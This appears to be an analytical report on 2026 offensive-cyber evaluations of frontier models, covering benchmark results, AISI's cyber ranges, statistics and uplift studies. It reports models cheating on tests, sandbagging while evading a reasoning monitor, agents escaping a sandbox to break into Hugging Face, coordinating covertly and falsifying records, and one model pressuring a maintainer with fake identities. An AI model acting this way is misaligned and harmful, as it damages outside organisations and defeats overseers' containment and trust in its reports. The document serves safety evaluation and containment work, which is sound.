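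In September 2026, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium ones and 39% on Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

Irregular assigned these tiers by predicting each challenge's difficulty, and the predictions don't fit the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Perhaps difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. This makes it less clear what failing the Elite tier means. The tier also has only seven challenges, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each would fail all seven almost half the time.

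Irregular's narrower Atomic Challenges are nearly saturated. Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94%. Well-defined exercises are probably much easier than real products, which would explain why Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws here but 38% on FrontierCyber. Evasion, or avoiding detection, barely improved, from Sol's 51% to Astra's 52%. This matters because an intruder who sets off alarms may not get far on a well-defended network.

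Irregular had already found that recent models were close to saturating its single-task tests, including those it rated hard. It responded by building scenarios that require a model to combine several skills, as its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten such multi-stage operations, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, and Sol solved six. These scenarios are a step towards cyber ranges, where a model attempts a complete attack on a simulated network.

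### Expert-led tests

Human experts can try a model on targets that no benchmark includes and check whether an apparent success is real. In the browser and operating-system tests that OpenAI cited when it called Astra Critical, experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could search the web and divide the work of finding flaws among up to 64 subagents (AI agents that it directs).

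Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the defences in the official release, a problem that an automatic grader could easily have missed. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

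Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra exploited a browser only with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The conclusions may differ because the organisations chose different targets, allowed different amounts of time and computing power, or defined "hardened" differently.

### When models break the rules

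Capture-the-flag tasks have rules about which systems a model may attack. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it examined had tried to break these rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Without being told to cheat, some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer.

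The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates may be higher, because AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and suspects that training methods matter more.

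How much cheating affects a score depends on how often it works and how testers handle it. Suppose a model recovers the flag in 70 of 100 runs and breaks the rules in 12. If none of the violations helped, the 70% score is sound. If all 12 produced flags, only 58 of the successes were honest. Testers could then report 58%, or leave out the 12 runs and report 66%. Neither correction is perfect, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut.

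AISI checks the records of its published evaluations by hand, which takes time. To its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. Other testers have had more trouble. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable. When AISI did so, models often did not admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also of limited use. Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions.

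The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI added tempting but off-limits targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol pursued them 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in September AISI found that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install.

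Scores can also be too low because a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. Astra is unlikely to have sandbagged on its hacking tests, because its scores were high, but sandbagging would be a serious possibility if a later model did unexpectedly badly.

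## Tests of complete attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a complete attack. Testers give the model a starting point and a goal, such as taking data from a protected database, and it has to work out the steps itself. Capture-the-flag tasks and exploit benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time. A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many computers, and AISI estimates that such an attack takes human experts hours to weeks.

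A model that usually succeeds at each step of an attack can still fail most attempts at the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If it cannot retry a failed step, it would complete only 19% of its attempts, because 0.95³² is about 0.19. If it could notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, it would complete 92%. Success in a long attack therefore depends heavily on recovering from errors. These figures are only an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model may well repeat its mistake.

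According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order, choose between branches or fix problems they caused. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but they seem more likely to overestimate the risk from a model that fails in this way. They would underestimate the risk from a model that had mediocre skills but was very good at combining them.

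AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described these as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began to design its own networks, with a mix of operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software. But the two ranges it used in spring 2026 still had no defensive software.

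### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The first of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder reports that the network has around 20 computers in four sections. The model starts inside the network without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between computers and finally extract data from an internal database. AISI built a 32-step attack route through the network and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

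*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps of the attack into nine milestones, so testers can also score incomplete attacks. The model repeatedly thinks, runs a command and reads the result. It can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap that AISI uses to measure trends on single tasks. The software around the model condenses earlier parts of the record, which makes such long attempts possible.

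In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages distinguish between models that never finish, but they don't measure how close a model came, since the last ten steps may be much harder than the first ten. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so AISI expected it would have done better with a higher limit.

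AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems, so AISI learned little about whether the model could attack industrial controls. Any range with a fixed sequence of steps can have this problem, because a model that gets stuck early cannot show whether it could complete the later steps.

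AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. AISI pointed out that abilities can jump like this without the release of a new model. A developer that keeps training a model after an outside test may therefore release a noticeably stronger version than the one tested.

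AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and later reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change. It may have run the model again, tested a different version or graded one of the attempts differently. The difference is too small to mean much, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would get different totals in two sets of ten attempts about four times in five.

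### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The designers considered how an attacker might approach the network and set up its defences accordingly.

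*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gives it no further guidance.

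The biggest change from the earlier ranges is that AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an unintended route. This is more realistic, but it makes failure harder to interpret. When testers plant a route, they know the range is solvable, so a model that fails has missed something. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure.

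GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

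Those five hours are better compared with the time a team of human attackers would need, as in AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones. Some news coverage compared them with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

AISI also examined how the two Astra models succeeded. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, this work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems, and AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. Those ranges required little of it, because a model can follow a planted route with known techniques, so the models may have been capable of some original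 research before AISI had a test that required it.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

With so few runs, luck can change a score a lot. A 95% confidence interval roughly shows which true success rates are compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in every run, the bottom of the exact interval is the true success rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of doing so. For 12 runs, this rate is about 74%, because 0.735¹² is about 0.025.

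| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
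| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one on The Last Ones, but this is weak evidence that it was better at that range. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 runs. With that total, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much 37% of the time by chance. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. The first successes on Cooling Tower are not conclusive either, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

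If the true success rate were only 7%, the bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10, an attacker would still have about even odds of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But attempts on a real company are unlikely to be independent, since the first failure may alert its defenders.

The contrast on Zero Energy is much clearer. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts and failed them all. If it were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that Sol would have all five failures and Astra all 12 successes would be about one in 6,000. The two Astra models can't be ranked by success rate, but a typical run clearly cost less with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run makes little difference, because the interval for that model's success rate would still start at 62% if the run counted as a failure.

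The results are also limited because all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can reliably defeat that network, but not what share of other hardened networks it could defeat. More runs on Zero Energy would not help estimate that share. That would require tests on many different networks, and AISI took five months to build this one.

### Missing defences and an unintended foothold

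AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get from the released product. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the company launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests.

The network also lacked some defences that a careful company would have. Its security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system watched for or responded to intrusions. The models could therefore spend 15 or 40 hours experimenting without anyone locking an account or disconnecting a machine. Thesis9 notes that the result can't show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network. Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that they would avoid detection, since GPT-6 Astra averaged only 52% on tasks that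 involved doing so.

In April AISI said that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, and Zero Energy has neither. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need active defenders, because simpler settings have become too easy for models. But they warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might beat one team and lose to another, so testers would have to decide which team represents a typical target.

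AISI also turned off a group of built-in Windows protections because they worked badly on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The missing updates are fairly realistic, since many organisations are slow to install them. The effect of turning off the Windows protections is harder to judge.

The network is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems, old forgotten equipment or real users. These differences could have helped the models by giving them less to search, or hindered them by leaving fewer mistakes to exploit and nobody to deceive.

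The most awkward caveat is that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, although they still had no login details. AISI had intended them to start outside the protected part of the network. It treats the result as a test of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. For the next version, AISI plans separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start inside it.

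This error limits what AISI can conclude about breaking in from outside, but the result is still useful. Attacks on The Last Ones also started inside the network, so the foothold makes Zero Energy more like that earlier range than AISI had planned. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, though an experienced security team might have found this one before an attacker did.

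Sol's failure is less conclusive than Astra's success. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Other testers have seen a similar change alter a ranking. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Mythos finished when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap.

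### How AISI and the NCSC interpret the result

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks the models' abilities probably go further, and that better software around them, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Calling the result a floor is reasonable for the network that AISI tested, but it is less clear that this holds for real networks, where an alert defender might stop a model that had succeeded every time in the simulation.

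According to AISI, the result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical level. Zero Energy is relevant to the novel-attack condition in OpenAI's definition, which requires a model to attack a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The evidence that the models found a novel attack and worked without help is strong, because AISI planted no route and gave them only their objective.

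Whether the target was hardened enough is more debatable. The network had nobody on watch and some protections switched off, so it could be considered only "reasonably hardened", OpenAI's wording for its lower High level. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Still, a government tester has now seen the behaviour that OpenAI's condition describes, on a network that OpenAI did not design.

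The NCSC responded on the day of AISI's announcement. Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

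This advice would have been sensible before the test as well. The attacks the NCSC was seeing in practice were also much less inventive than Astra's. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, a week earlier, the agency had described an increase since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. Attackers were using existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. For most organisations, the immediate danger is probably that attackers will exploit familiar mistakes faster. Zero Energy is a warning about what could happen to better-defended organisations if attackers get models as capable as Astra without safeguards.

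### How fast the ability is growing

AISI estimates the pace of progress from its single-task tests. It takes the length of task, in expert working time, that the most capable models at each point in time complete 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve. If the length starts at L₀ and doubles every d months, after t months it is:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that task length doubles every 4.7 months, replacing a November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the older rate.

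The curve is based on a small number of models, so AISI checked how much the February estimate depended on any one of them. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth by factors of about 7.6 and 5.3, so the estimate doesn't depend much on any particular model.

If AISI had overestimated how long every task takes humans by the same percentage, the doubling time would not change. But if it had overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. This could have happened, since only six tasks have lengths of eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few experts on them.

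METR's independent data on software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, imply a similar rate. The length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 by this estimate, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's result is due to a peculiarity of its hacking tasks, but both organisations use the same general method, so its weaknesses could affect both estimates.

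Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump was also hard to measure because the longest task would take a person only 12 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model often fails.

Ranges could provide such tasks, but AISI had only two in the spring and left them out of the calculation. The Zero Energy range hasn't solved the problem so far. AISI considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, and hasn't yet tested other companies' models on it. The result therefore doesn't give a new doubling time or show how much better Astra is than Mythos Preview.

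AISI has nevertheless raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing. It had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. The range took five months to build, which is slightly more than one doubling time at the February rate. Even at that rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would have doubled before AISI could use the range.

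## When cyber tests harm outside systems

To find out how well a model can hack, testers switch off its safeguards, give it realistic tools and tell it to attack a simulated target. If the model can reach the internet, the test can turn into an attack on a real company. This happened several times in 2026. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, Irregular had left a connection open by accident, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal.

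### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious break-in began on 8 July, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on the ExploitGym benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, took administrator-level control of a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) said the agents also used four accounts on other online services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models or datasets.

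OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training had reached the internet through the same service. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the escape. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

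OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had at first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR assessed. METR's conclusions are somewhat uncertain, because its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

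### AISI's test in July

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces this to a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity, which had by then been going on for up to three days.

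Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to overstep, Sol would account for at most one of the ten only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so one agent's behaviour could have inflated the count for Mythos 5.

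According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack but did not explain what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. Still, impossible tasks played a part in both this incident and OpenAI's. Broken tasks used to make only test scores unreliable, but with these models they are also a safety hazard.

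### Claude in Irregular's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations between April and July. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. All four happened in environments built by Irregular. The prompts described these environments to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet.

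| Model | What was affected | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Systems belonging to third parties | Not yet studied in depth; it attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target; the model copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
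| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package from a public registry, and a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

OpenAI's models also attacked a real website in Irregular's tests, because it had the same name as a fictional target. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models from several of its customers attacked the same site. The public disclosures therefore overstate the number of separate failures. However, Irregular's claim that the issue came from a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario.

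Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Irregular doesn't name its customers, so it is unclear how much these cases overlap with the others.

Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so much on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the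 model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

AISI's researchers found much the same in simulations of their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. Newer models may be better. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high for testers to rely on a model to notice that it has left the exercise.

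### What the testers changed

Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face incident in a bill on 23 July, and the European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their tests. The testers had already begun making their own changes.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the compromised download service from its research environment and, at first, denied test and training workloads any outbound network access. It also stopped all work on the research model and restricted access to its stored copies. It used its two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI accepts that the stricter controls slow its research.

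Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It resumed them under new rules, which it also asks outside testers to follow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers let the model look for ways out, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
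- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- A live monitor ends any run that goes outside the agreed scope.

Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". The first is a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection open. The second would then be false, which would give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

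In October Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during both evaluations and everyday internal use.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and worked on its security with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that under its new approach, a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine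 (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*) that detecting incidents afterwards will not be enough.

### What the incidents show about ability

Because these incidents involved real systems, they are valuable evidence of what models can do outside a test. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face case that the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges carry over to real systems. I think this is right, at least for well-resourced groups of agents. The agents in that case found unknown flaws without seeing the source code, combined them with other weaknesses and got deep into the systems of a company that had its own security team.

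It is less clear what a single agent could have done. METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Most published scores come from one agent, or one agent directing a few others, so they may understate what hundreds of cooperating agents can do. The incident also involved an expensive research model that no outside attacker had.

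Hugging Face's defenders detected and stopped the agents, but only after the damage was done. Login details that users had accidentally made public also helped the agents. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar methods with new speed and autonomy. That is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary methods are much more dangerous if an attacker no longer needs skilled people to carry them out.

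The cases in Irregular's environments are weaker evidence of capability. Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular points out that most frontier models could have broken into the poorly defended site that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one company, so its success is little indication of how it would do against a typical company. The incidents may be more informative about the victims, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

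These findings don't show how often attempted break-ins succeed, because the companies searched for successful break-ins to real systems, and failed attempts are less likely to come to light. They also don't give a general rate at which models overstep. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI also counted lesser actions and all its agents had internet access.

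The incidents also don't show what criminals could do with the released products. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Both companies were assessing their own safeguards, and a determined user would try to get around them.

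### Whether isolation hides what models can do

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it could miss risks that appear after release. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. The concern is reasonable, since a model may fail a task because it can't get a program or look up how a product works. But Irregular gives no figure for how much isolation lowers scores.

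Internet access can also make scores too high, because a model may find a published solution. A lower score from an isolated test could therefore be more accurate.

Testers have so far responded by making internet access an exception. AISI now requires a positive reason for it and is building finer controls into its ranges to keep them realistic. Anthropic will consider it for outside tests of unreleased models if the run can be reliably stopped when the model goes out of scope. Another option is to supply approved tools from inside the test environment. OpenAI's download service did this, but the agents escaped through it, so testers have to secure anything they add for realism.

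Live monitoring looks more promising because it need not make the test less realistic. Unlike a filter that blocks all hacking, a monitor can block attacks on outside systems and still let the model attack the simulated ones. However, the two kinds of attack are hard to tell apart when the whole record looks suspicious. According to Irregular, its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a programme of 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

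Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. However, a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Checking where the model's traffic goes is probably safer than relying on its explanation.

Better containment may slow testing more than it reduces realism. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, which leaves little time to check every environment and read the records. AISI's changes, at least, have not prevented it from finding very strong abilities, since it announced the Zero Energy results two months after resuming most tests. The Zero Energy range also had a setup error, but the error AISI described exposed only simulated systems.

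## From test scores to real help for attackers

A model that can break into a test network is clearly capable, but the harm it adds depends on what attackers could do without it. Most cyber tests don't measure this added harm. To estimate it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, or look at what attackers have done with models.

### Calculating uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift against the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. If the outcome is success at a task, the calculation is a subtraction:

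uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative

The same comparison works for the time, money or skill a task requires, except that a lower figure with the model then counts as uplift.

Suppose a novice and an expert each try to break into the same simulated network. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Best alternative | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
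| Novice's success rate | 5% | 45% | 40 percentage points |
| Expert's success rate | 90% | 92% | 2 percentage points |
| Expert's time per attempt | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour |

Testers would judge this model almost harmless if they recruited only experts and alarming if they recruited only novices. The outcome they measure matters just as much. If the model cut the expert's time per attempt to four hours, the expert could make ten attempts in a 40-hour week instead of four, and would succeed about nine times instead of three or four. The success rate would still rise by only two points.

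*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify how researchers designed a study, what quantity they estimated or whether the effect was good or bad.

### People with and without a model

Few controlled studies have compared people doing cyber tasks with and without a model. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three chains of hacking challenges, covering networks, operating systems and software flaws.

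Most of the gains from AI access in completing whole chains were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

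This is weak evidence that the models gave little help. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had only about 40 people, and chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by 20 points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift. Refusals also reduced the measured effect, since half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

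RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running Claude as a programming agent. Sperisen and colleagues report that, with models available in April 2026 and prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours and had used models as chatbots. The follow-up had no novices or control group, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary people would succeed, but it suggests that the trial's results were out of date by the time they appeared.

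A newer study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects. It recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its weaknesses. It paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical simulated network. Experts scored each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point for revealing minor information to eight for giving full control of a system.

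| | With a model | Without a model | Model working alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal system | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Tested something outside the agreed scope | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |

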